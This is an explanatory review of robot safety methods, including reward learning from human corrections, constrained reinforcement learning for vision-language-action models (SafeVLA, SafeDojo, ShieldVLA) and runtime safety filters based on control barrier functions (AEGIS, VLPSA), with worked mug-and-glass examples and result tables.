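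The comparisons after the push were most useful for inferring the person's goal, while those before it helped predict when people would intervene. Combining the two worked well on both tests, even for people whose data the researchers had left out of training. An arm that can predict an intervention might be able to slow down before anyone has to push it. But neither test shows whether a robot acting on the learned values would disturb fewer objects, and the participants never ranked motions side by side.

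Designers can also use comparisons to check a reward that somebody has already written. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of motions, and the designer checks which motion in each pair the reward ranks higher. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), so a reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. The designer can calculate the coefficient without training a robot.

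In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for a small simulated problem. Access to the coefficient increased by 41% the rate at which they picked rewards that produced good policies, and 82% of them preferred having it.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder job, tuning eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. Rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient produced landings on the target pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, as people who saw the coefficient made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 for those who didn't. So the researchers also trained rewards to maximize a smoothed version of the coefficient directly. In three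 simulated tasks, this did at least as well as the standard way of learning from comparisons.

The coefficient can be high despite a serious error, because every pair counts equally. If the reward gets only one pair in 15 wrong, and that pair includes a broken glass, the coefficient is still 0.87.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

A robot can't learn a concern by changing its weights if the reward has no feature for it. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the designer has supplied the relevant features, as does the spacecraft study. Suppose the mug reward has no feature for laptops, and someone pushes the arm away from a laptop beside the glass. The update will raise w2, so the arm will keep further from glasses everywhere and still pass over laptops.

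One reply is to have the robot learn new features. In an existing method, a person moves the arm from a place where the concern is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is absent. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along that path. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found a weakness in this method. They put a cup beside the laptop, but the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could learn this from arm movements alone.

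Their solution is to replay the same robot motion while the person rearranges objects in a virtual scene. If the motion becomes acceptable once the laptop has moved, the laptop must have been the problem. From this feedback, one of their models learned roughly the right feature, while two others marked too wide an area as off limits. The researchers produced all the feedback themselves, so it isn't clear how well ordinary users would do.

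New features can also cause problems, since each one is another possible explanation for the next correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method in which people correct the robot in words and the software edits its features. In tests with real users' corrections, FLEX learned the intended reward and continued to perform well, while the comparison methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

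Another reply is that the robot can ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues therefore measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, the robot says it is uncertain about that distance and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

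In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the intended reward better with these targeted questions than with random questions or more demonstrations. But it can only ask about features on its candidate list. Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge which of these features are relevant. The model would probably pick out the laptop but may miss less obvious concerns.

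### Rare harms and disagreement

People can only correct problems they see or foresee. If a shortcut topples the glass once in a hundred runs, someone who watches ten runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Until then, they may have no reason to object to the shortcut.

Simulation can help here, because a program like He and Dragan's can show people situations they would rarely meet. Designers can also ask people about risks directly by using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which can compare policies with several possible outcomes as well as single motions. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, the choice is between a car that crashes on one trip in ten and a car that stays parked. People's answers would expose the kind of error that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. The choice is much harder when one robot breaks a glass once in 10,000 trips and the other breaks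 one in 1,000 but is a second faster.

Disagreement between people is less of a problem when each has their own robot or the robot can learn separate weights for each user. But if two people share a table, and one wants the arm to hurry while the other wants it to keep its distance, an average of their weights may bring it closer than the second person would accept. The studies also draw on a narrow group of people. Bajcsy and colleagues' participants all had technical backgrounds, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) analyses corrections from 120 members of a university community. Children or frail people may well want something different from an arm near their face.

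The robot can keep a range of possible weights, as in inverse reward design, and act cautiously when those weights rate a path differently. This would protect the more sensitive person, though the other would have to wait longer for the mug. This approach also takes a lot of computation. Losey and colleagues found that tracking the probabilities of two candidate weights worked slightly better than keeping a single best guess but needed too much computation for larger problems, so their arm uses the single guess.

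### Why a learned preference is not a guarantee

After the push in the mug example, w2 is 0.3 and the arm takes the detour. If someone then puts a fruit bowl in the way and the detour takes 8 seconds instead of 6, it scores 2, while the direct path still scores 3.6. The arm will again pass two centimetres from the glass, which is what the person had tried to stop. At this weight, eight centimetres of extra clearance are worth 2.4 seconds, so the arm takes the direct path if the detour adds more time than that.

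The person can push again and raise w2 further, but for any finite weight there is a delay long enough to make the arm take the direct path. They may be happy with that, or they may have meant that the arm should never come so close. The push looks the same in both cases, and the update rule always turns it into an exchange rate. (Some methods infer limits from demonstrations instead.)

The robot can also behave badly while it is still learning. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* showed participants the motions in simulation for safety, because some of the comparison methods made the arm move erratically. Bajcsy and colleagues let people touch a real arm, but used a controller that made it give way when pushed, whatever weights it had learned. If the person at the table wants a limit, the designer has to state it separately from the reward, and can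 do so in training.

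## The case for constraints during training

People may be able to name a minimum distance, or the number of accidents they would accept, even if they can't say what a centimetre of clearance is worth. Training under a constraint lets the designer state that limit in physical units and leaves the software to find the weight that achieves it. Anyone can then run the robot, measure how close it comes to people and objects, and compare the result with the limit. A weight of 0.25 can't be checked this way, because no measurement would show that it is wrong.

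A constraint can also allow harmless behaviour. In the tofu experiments, an unaided robot trained with a penalty on all stress learned never to pick up the block. If a constraint counts only stress above the level that damages tofu, the robot has no reason to avoid a gentle grip. The designer can also set a separate limit for each concern, in its own unit, without deciding how to weigh newtons against centimetres.

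### From a budget to a weight

The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximize E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs, and d is the budget. A problem with several kinds of cost can have a budget for each. (Researchers usually discount later rewards and costs, so that they count for less.)

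Most of the work on VLAs solves this problem with the *Lagrangian method*. It trains the policy on a weighted reward, reward − λ·cost, in which the multiplier λ changes during training. After each round of training, the software measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + α·(average cost − d)

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes.

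In the mug example, let the cost be closeness to the glass, with a budget of 2 centimetres per run on average. As before, the direct path earns 6 points and has a closeness of 8, and the detour earns 4 points and has a closeness of 0. Suppose these are the only paths, λ starts at 0.1, α is 0.02, and the policy always learns the path that currently scores higher. The first three updates are:

| Update | λ | Direct path | Detour | Path taken | Cost | New λ |
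|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5.20 | 4 | direct | 8 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.24 | 4 | direct | 8 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.28 | 4 | detour | 0 | 0.30 |

The multiplier then falls to 0.26 and 0.22, at which point the direct path wins again and the cycle repeats. The software has found the exchange rate of 0.25 that the designer would otherwise have had to work out, and it hovers around that value. Over a full cycle, the arm takes the direct path once and the detour three times, so its average cost is exactly 2. In practice, policies change gradually and choose actions with some randomness, so training can settle on a mixture of the two paths. (Fixed weights can miss solutions of this kind.)

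The method also works with the fruit bowl, which made the learned preference fail by lengthening the detour to 8 seconds. If the designer trains on tables with such a bowl, the multiplier will automatically rise to about 0.5, where the detour becomes worthwhile again. But the multiplier adjusts only during training, so it won't change in response to anything new on the table once the policy is finished.

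In an early use of constraints in manipulation, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar trained a 24-joint robot hand to move an object to a target (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2023). They set a simple geometric limit on where the hand could go and used Constrained Policy Optimization, which chooses each change to the policy so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. With the limit, the hand learned to move towards the object sooner, and it mastered the task with about as much practice as it needed without the limit. So a constraint need not slow learning, at least when it rules out movements that don't help with the task. Avoiding a glass is harder, because the quickest path is often one the constraint forbids.

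### A household robot with five kinds of hazard

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA that controls a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes. The VLA had already learned by imitation to find objects, pick them up and fetch them. Further training required it to keep the number of unsafe events within a set limit.

A robot learns to avoid only the hazards it meets in training, so the researchers set out to provoke unsafe behaviour. They used 150,000 generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects, and made sure that the robot would often encounter five kinds of hazard:

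- *Fragile collections.* The software groups movable objects that stand close together. It records a cost if the robot touches such a group while handling something else and an item in it falls, shifts or breaks.
- *Critical points.* Some objects are precariously placed, like a knife on the edge of a table. The software finds them by giving every object a tiny push and noting which ones move. The robot incurs a cost if it disturbs one of them, even by bumping the table.
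- *Dangerous equipment.* Any contact with items such as a hot stove or exposed wiring counts.
- *Blind spots.* The robot hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- *Corners.* The robot gets stuck or collides in a confined space.

Each violation adds one to the cost, however serious it is. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run in homes the robot had not seen. The first method, FLaRe, trains the same VLA for task success alone. The second subtracts the cost from FLaRe's reward as an ordinary penalty.

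| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, the multiplier reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 83.58%. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3.85% relative increase in success rate, or about 3 percentage points. One reason safety improved without lowering the success rate may be that collisions seldom help a robot find or fetch anything. FLaRe's costs were higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

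The researchers also tried several fixed penalties, but none that kept the cost within the budget succeeded as often as the multiplier. This contradicts the handover experiments in ContactRL, where the tuned reward did better than the multiplier. In both papers the researchers' own method did better, and they probably tuned it most, so neither result shows which approach is better in general.

How well a robot keeps to its budget depends on the situations in which it was trained. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in single rooms without the special hazards, the average cost for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty, and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

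The total cost also doesn't show what happened to fragile objects. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, so most of the improvement came from driving into fewer things. Events involving fragile collections fell from 0.25 to 0.025 per run, and those involving precarious objects fell from 0.22 to 0.055, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These numbers are small and the rise may be chance, but nothing in the training would have prevented it. The software added all five costs together and used one multiplier, so the robot could stay within budget by improving on the common hazards while getting worse on a rare one. Separate budgets would prevent this, but there would be more multipliers to adjust.

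The researchers set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost. For finding an object, that allows about 2.3 unsafe events per run, compared with about twelve for FLaRe. They say this is common practice and avoids picking an arbitrary number. It makes sense for comparing methods, but it isn't based on how much safety a home needs, and a household would hardly accept two unsafe events per errand.

Still, a stated budget makes it possible to check the robot. It averaged 1.9 events in unseen homes, which is within the budget. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials of the scenes, it averaged between 2.5 and 3.2. Zhang and colleagues describe the safety benefits as largely preserved, and the robot remained far safer than FLaRe was in ordinary scenes, but these changes in appearance were enough to put it over the budget set for training.

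### Limits in newton-metres and metres per second

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, come closer to the ideal of limits a designer can read off a data sheet. They simulated a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, walking under lunar gravity and moving its gripper to a given position and angle. The limits include 35 newton-metres of torque at the knees, a walking speed of 0.25 metres per second, and leg joints within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of their normal posture.

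The training method enforces these limits without a multiplier. Each violation cancels a share of the reward that the robot could still earn, as if the run had ended with a certain probability. For most limits, this probability grows with the size of the violation, up to 25% per time step. The robot acts 50 times a second, so a maximum violation lasting a fifth of a second leaves it with about 6% of its later reward. The probability is 100% for three events that must never happen: tipping over, touching something with a part other than the feet, and landing with more than 150 newtons on a foot.

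The researchers trained another policy with only the three strictest limits to find out what the others contributed. They report that it tracked the target about as well, but give no error figures. It exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the fully constrained policy, and its legs were outside their normal posture 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.5%. The task reward evidently did not discourage high knee torque, and adding the other limits seems to have had little effect on tracking.

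The limits also worked fairly independently. Removing only the posture limit raised the time spent outside it to 53% but hardly changed the other violations. Removing the speed limit nearly doubled the time spent above it, from 12% to 22%, and also had little effect on the rest. A designer can therefore adjust one limit without revisiting all the others. Weights are harder to adjust separately, as the force weight in ContactRL showed.

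However, the comparison policy had no incentive to respect the missing limits, so the result doesn't show that constraints would work better than a carefully weighted penalty on knee torque. During training, the limits applied to the legs and body but not to the arm's joints, because the arm never touches anything in this task. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test gripping or wiping.

Even the fully constrained robot exceeded the speed limit 12% of the time. The most distant targets were 2.5 metres away and a run lasted 10 seconds, so the robot could reach them without breaking the limit only by walking at exactly 0.25 metres per second from the start. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as the intended behaviour of a limit with a bounded penalty. That seems reasonable for walking speed on an empty plain, but it would not be for the distance to someone's face. The designer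 can set the speed limit in physical units, but it is not a hard constraint by the definition used here, because the robot can still trade it against the task.

### What an average allows

The main weakness of a CMDP is that its budget applies to an average. A limit at every moment is a different requirement:

- budget on expected cost: E[total cost] ≤ d
- limit at every moment: cost = 0 at every step of every run

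In the mug example, the arm met its budget of 2 centimetres by taking the direct path a quarter of the time. On those runs it passed 2 centimetres from the glass, as it did before it had a budget. The person at the table, who asked for more distance, would probably feel ignored each time that happened.

A limit on average cost does not distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. Suppose the cost is the force on a person's hand above a safe level. One policy exceeds that level by 1 newton in every run, while another exceeds it by 100 newtons in one run out of a hundred and stays within it in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1 newton, so both meet a limit of 1 newton, and training will favor whichever does the task faster.

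*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) retested SafeVLA and counted a run as successful only if it contained no violations. The robot succeeded in 59% of searches and 34% of fetches. Zhang and colleagues had reported 86.5% and 63.7% without that condition. If the two sets of tests are comparable, about a third of successful searches and nearly half of successful fetches involved a violation, even though the policy's average cost was within its budget.

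A designer can instead constrain the average over only the worst runs, called *conditional value at risk*, which Zhang and colleagues suggest for future work. In the force example, the average over the worst 5% of runs is 1 newton for the first policy and 20 newtons for the second, so a budget of 1 newton would rule out the second. Training can also make the worst runs less severe without targeting them directly. In the distribution that Zhang and colleagues plot, the worst run with the multiplier had about one thirty-fifth of the cost of the worst run with FLaRe.

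A seemingly simpler option is to set the budget to zero, which requires every run to be free of violations because cost can't be negative. But the multiplier then rises with every violation and never falls, because cost can't drop below the budget. This may leave the robot too cautious to do anything. Testing also can't confirm that the average is really zero. The lunar robot completed 5,000 runs without breaking any of its three strictest limits, but a robot with a true failure rate of one run in 1,700 would do the same about 5% of the time.

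### Asking whether the robot can still avoid harm

Tayal and Nambi argue that the Lagrangian method leaves occasional serious violations because it doesn't check whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current situation. They also argue that the multiplier penalizes cost even where there is no danger, which can make the robot hesitant.

Their remedy comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory. It starts with a safety margin, a number that is positive in safe states and negative once a violation has occurred, such as the distance between the arm and the glass. The value of a state is then the lowest margin that the robot will reach from there if it does its best to stay safe:

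value = max over policies of (min over time of margin)

Suppose the arm is 6 centimetres from the glass and moving so fast that it needs 8 centimetres to stop. If it can't swerve, the value is already −2, while an ordinary collision cost would still be zero because the arm hasn't hit anything yet. Unlike a sum of costs, the value depends on the single worst moment, so a long stretch of good behaviour can't make up for a crash.

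During training, a neural network called a *critic* learns to estimate this value. In states where the estimate is well above zero, the software trains the policy for task reward alone. It treats all other states as unsafe, and there it ignores the task and trains the policy to raise the safety value. A multiplier remains, but it only sets how strongly the software corrects the policy in the unsafe states.

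The critic needs a margin for every camera image, and nobody can measure one by hand for thousands of images. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model rate each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and calibrate the ratings with a record of whether anything unsafe happened in the run. This makes the method usable without a precise simulator. It also makes the constraint somewhat less appealing, because the limit is now based on a model's rating of an image instead of a distance in centimetres.

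Across five simulated environments, violation-free success averaged 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA. The paper also reports a 57% reduction in cost, but the figures in its main table give an average reduction of about 47%. The environment most like the mug example has an arm reaching past an upright cylinder on a table. There, violation-free success rose from 34% to 45% and average cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5.

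Separating the two kinds of training seems to explain much of the gain. When the researchers kept the same critic but used it to apply a penalty in every state, violation-free success in a navigation task fell from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose slightly. They tested this in only one environment.

The approach is an improvement, but the arm still failed or did something unsafe in more than half of its attempts to reach past one cylinder. The theory guarantees safety only if the critic's value estimate is exact, and a critic trained on a limited number of runs will make mistakes, especially about dangers the robot rarely encountered. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge this and describe their safety claims as empirical. They have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

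### Harm during training

The Lagrangian method raises the multiplier only after the robot has exceeded its budget, so the robot has to cause harm in order to learn. In SafeVLA, unsafe events usually fell below the budget of 2.3 per run within about a million time steps. If training runs were no longer than the 600 steps allowed in testing, a million steps is at least 1,600 runs, and a real robot would have caused several thousand unsafe events before it first met its budget. These events do no harm in a simulator, but someone has to build one that resembles the real kitchen closely enough for what the robot learns to carry over.

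*SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a VLA in a learned simulator. The researchers further trained a video-generation model on recordings of a robot arm until it could predict what the camera would see after a given series of movements. The VLA then practises inside these predicted videos. One network estimates whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step. All the recorded collisions came from a conventional simulator. For the tests on a real robot, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so collecting the data did not require breaking real objects.

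The cost of a run is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. A brief collision therefore counts almost as much in a long run as in a short one. The budget is 0.2, and the multiplier changes by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and the budget.

The policy completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision when obstacles were near the target object, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 39% for a policy that had only imitated collision-free demonstrations. Its advantage over SafeVLA almost disappeared (49.62% against 49.5%) when obstacles were further from the target but in the arm's path, an arrangement that none of the policies had trained on. On a real arm, the policy completed 70% of its attempts at five tasks without a collision, more than any other method, although the researchers urge caution because they ran few trials.

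Their experiments also cast doubt on the claim that training finds the right weight by itself. On one task, the policy's rate of collision-free success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. The starting value matters because the multiplier falls slowly. With a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, it can drop by at most 0.01 per update, and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. A multiplier that starts at 0.6 is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates. The researchers chose 0.2 after seeing these results, which is much the same as tuning a weight. SafeVLA's multiplier started near zero and could adjust over millions of steps, so its starting value probably mattered less.

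A budget met in a learned simulator also may not hold outside it. In *SafeDojo*, the average predicted cost at the end of training was 0.101, within the budget of 0.2, but this is one network's estimate of contact in videos that another network generated. *SafeDojo* notes that this result does not show that the real robot stays within its budget. Prediction errors can also build up over a long task, and the estimate covers only whether the arm touches an obstacle, not how hard.

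The designer can still measure collisions on the real arm and train again if there are too many. But once the arm is in someone's home, these methods don't check a movement before the arm makes it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues propose combining their trained policy with a certified safety filter, because limits enforced only through lost reward can't ensure that each movement is safe.

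## The case for limits enforced while the robot moves

A safety filter works while the robot is in use, so it can stop an unsafe movement that training failed to prevent.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts. The *monitor* checks whether a command is safe. The *fallback* is something the robot can always do to stay safe, such as braking. The *intervention rule* sets how the filter overrides a command that fails the check. If the robot starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter rejects every command that fails the check, the robot stays safe indefinitely.

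This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its commands, which is the main attraction of filters. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes one common type as compatible with any policy, including a neural network. Nobody can confirm from a VLA's weights that it will never swing the arm into a wine glass, but an inspector can check a filter's equations, measure how accurately the cameras locate the glass, and test how quickly the arm brakes. Those checks still hold if the manufacturer later replaces the VLA.

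A filter also doesn't require retraining the VLA. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VLSA* that training a VLA to be safe takes a lot of computing power and requires examples of safe behaviour, which are expensive to collect on real robots. With a filter, a designer can increase the clearance from 10 centimetres to 15 by changing one number.

The limit also holds when the task gets harder. In the mug example, the arm had learned from a push to prefer a detour around the glass, but it went back to passing the glass when a fruit bowl made the detour longer. A filter would still block the direct path, because its check doesn't depend on how long the detour takes.

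### Slowing down before the limit

A filter that let the arm move freely and then halted it 10 centimetres from the glass would act too late, since an arm can't stop instantly. A *control barrier function* (CBF) makes the arm slow down as it approaches. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

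rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. So h may fall, but no faster than α·h, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the limit.

Suppose that the arm is moving straight towards the glass, h is the distance minus 0.10 metres, and α is 2 per second:

| Distance to glass | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s |
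| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 m | −0.02 m | must retreat at 0.04 m/s or more |

If the arm starts at 0.25 metres and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, h equals 0.15·e^(−2t) after t seconds. It falls from 15 centimetres to about 2 centimetres after one second and about 3 millimetres after two, but never reaches zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give the general result in *Control Barrier Functions*. If h is a CBF and its slope is not zero at the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the robot in the safe set. If noise or model error pushes the robot out, the same condition brings it back, as in the last row of the table. The condition is much less restrictive than those of some earlier methods, which required that h never fall and so would have prevented the arm from ever getting closer to the glass than it was at the start.

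The filter still has to choose among the permitted commands. It takes the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimize ½·‖u − u_policy‖², subject to rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

Here u is the command sent to the motors and u_policy is the policy's command. Suppose the arm is 0.15 metres from the glass, and the policy commands 0.40 m/s towards it and 0.20 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the glass to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm moves past the glass. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it. With a single limit and no bounds on the motors, the solution is a short formula, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

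The task reward appears nowhere in this problem, so the arm can't cross the limit in exchange for a faster delivery.

The designer does have to choose α, which affects how late the arm slows down but not where the limit lies. A high value lets the arm work quickly near obstacles but requires it to brake hard. An arm that approaches as fast as the condition allows has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 0.30 m/s with α at 2, that is 0.6 m/s². With α at 10, the arm could approach at 1.5 m/s from the same distance but would have to decelerate at 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. If the motors can't do that, the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues note that motor limits make CBFs harder to design.

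### AEGIS, a filter for vision-language-action models

A CBF needs to know where the glass is, and a VLA works from camera images. The filter also has to know which objects to avoid. If it treated the mug as an obstacle, the arm could never pick it up. Hu and colleagues built AEGIS, a filter for VLAs, to solve both problems. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
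2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Two depth cameras turn that part of the scene into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the fifth of the points furthest from the centre, and then keeps only the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
5. The CBF is the distance between the ellipsoids, and the filter adjusts the VLA's commands 20 times a second.

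The last step takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle. Hu and colleagues set α at 10, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap between the ellipsoids is 5 centimetres.

They proved that the gripper in this design will never collide with the obstacle if four assumptions hold. The vision-language model must have assessed the hazard correctly, the software must not have discarded points belonging to the obstacle, the ellipsoids must completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper, and the ellipsoids must be apart at the start. The proof is that the filter keeps h from becoming negative, so the ellipsoids never overlap and the gripper and obstacle inside them cannot collide.

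The theorem covers one obstacle and the gripper, but not the elbow, a second glass, or any part of the mug that sticks out of the gripper's ellipsoid.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a benchmark based on an existing set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the arm rarely hit anything. They took 16 tasks and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 runs with objects in different positions, for a total of 1,600 runs. Of the four task groups, *Spatial* varies the layout, *Object* varies the target, *Goal* varies the instruction, and *Long* chains several steps together.

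AEGIS guarded π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The researchers compared it with π0.5 alone and with another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. In one setting the gripper could only change its position, and in the other it could also rotate. Each cell gives the percentage of runs without a collision, the percentage in which the robot completed the task, and the average number of time steps:

| Setting | Tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0.5 with AEGIS |
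|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Spatial | 12.8 / 35.8 / 238 | 15.3 / 59.8 / 202 | 75.5 / 73.3 / 188 |
| | Goal | 25.0 / 22.5 / 256 | 23.8 / 54.3 / 210 | 81.5 / 75.3 / 180 |
| | Object | 17.3 / 29.5 / 257 | 23.0 / 53.8 / 223 | 74.8 / 80.3 / 201 |
| | Long | 5.5 / 3.5 / 542 | 12.8 / 35.8 / 478 | 79.6 / 43.8 / 480 |
| | Average | 15.1 / 22.8 / 323 | 18.7 / 50.9 / 278 | 77.9 / 68.1 / 262 |
| With rotation | Spatial | 8.3 / 36.5 / 235 | 14.0 / 59.3 / 200 | 68.0 / 68.5 / 195 |
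| | Goal | 19.5 / 24.3 / 249 | 20.0 / 60.0 / 200 | 76.5 / 82.8 / 166 |
| | Object | 11.5 / 28.8 / 260 | 18.0 / 57.5 / 224 | 71.3 / 72.5 / 214 |
| | Long | 6.0 / 15.3 / 512 | 16.5 / 54.3 / 421 | 59.8 / 46.3 / 455 |
| | Average | 11.3 / 26.2 / 314 | 17.1 / 57.8 / 261 | 68.9 / 67.5 / 258 |

(Hu and colleagues print 5.7% as OpenVLA-OFT's average collision-free rate with rotation, but their figures for the four groups average 11.3%.)

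The filter quadrupled the share of collision-free runs, and the robot also completed more tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks the target. So a limit can help the task on a crowded table. Success fell only on the long tasks with rotation, from 54.3% to 46.3%, possibly because the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data. The researchers saw the VLA behave erratically after such detours.

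The benchmark makes the unfiltered VLA look worse than it would on an ordinary table, because every scene contains an obstacle deliberately placed in the robot's way. The success rates also include runs with collisions. With rotation, π0.5 alone completed 57.8% of its runs but avoided collisions in only 17.1%, so in at least 40% of all runs it finished the task but hit something.

Even with AEGIS, about 31% of the runs with rotation involved a collision. The theorem still holds, because in those runs either one of its assumptions was false or a part of the arm other than the gripper hit something. Hu and colleagues mainly blame the perception steps, which sometimes picked the wrong object or underestimated its size. They also tried AEGIS on a real arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered VLA hit, but they report no success rates for those trials.

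### Covering the whole arm and the mug

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the elbow, the held object and every obstacle the sensors can detect. Its filter covers the robot's surface with sample points, 679 of them in one set-up, and applies a CBF condition to each. Because there are gaps between the points, the software enlarges every obstacle by the point spacing, so that the whole surface stays clear of the real obstacles if all the points stay clear of the enlarged ones.

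When the gripper closes on a mug, the software encloses the mug in a bounding volume and adds points on the surface of that volume. From then on, the filter treats the mug as part of the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the robot and the held object will both avoid collisions, provided that the object doesn't move within the gripper, that the bounding volume contains it, and that this volume is clear of obstacles at the start. (A mug standing on a table breaks the last condition, since it touches the table. In that case the CBF condition moves it towards the safe set, as in the example where the arm was too close to the glass.)

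One function h has to cover all the obstacles, whatever their shape. The researchers compute it by solving Poisson's equation on a map of occupied space. The function behaves like the steady temperature in an evenly heated room where every obstacle's surface is held at zero degrees. It is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface. A finer map gives more precise results but takes longer to compute. With 1-centimetre cells throughout a 2.4-metre workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with a moving person. Using 3-centimetre cells, with 1-centimetre cells only around the task, cut this to 8.5 milliseconds.

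The filter then follows the VLA's planned path as closely as the safety conditions allow. The optimization can let the arm fall behind the path, at a penalty, but it can't relax a safety condition. So it still makes a weighted trade-off, but only among movements that respect the limits.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on SafeLIBERO and ran AEGIS again under the same rules:

| | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
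|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' because the rules for counting collisions and successes differ. AEGIS also received the identity of the obstacle in the new test, so the vision-language model couldn't select the wrong object.

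Protecting the held object greatly reduced collisions. VLPSA collided in 8.8% of runs with points on the held object and in 23.3% without them, not far below the 27.0% for AEGIS. VLPSA's advantage over AEGIS was largest in the long tasks, where VLPSA avoided collisions in 94.0% of runs and AEGIS in 59.8%.

Both filters roughly tripled the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without hitting anything, but VLPSA did no better than AEGIS on this measure. It gained safety mostly by turning collisions into harmless failures. It failed without a collision in 39% of runs, compared with 19% for AEGIS. Some of these failures happened because the VLA kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Failing to get the mug is still much better than breaking a wine glass on the table.

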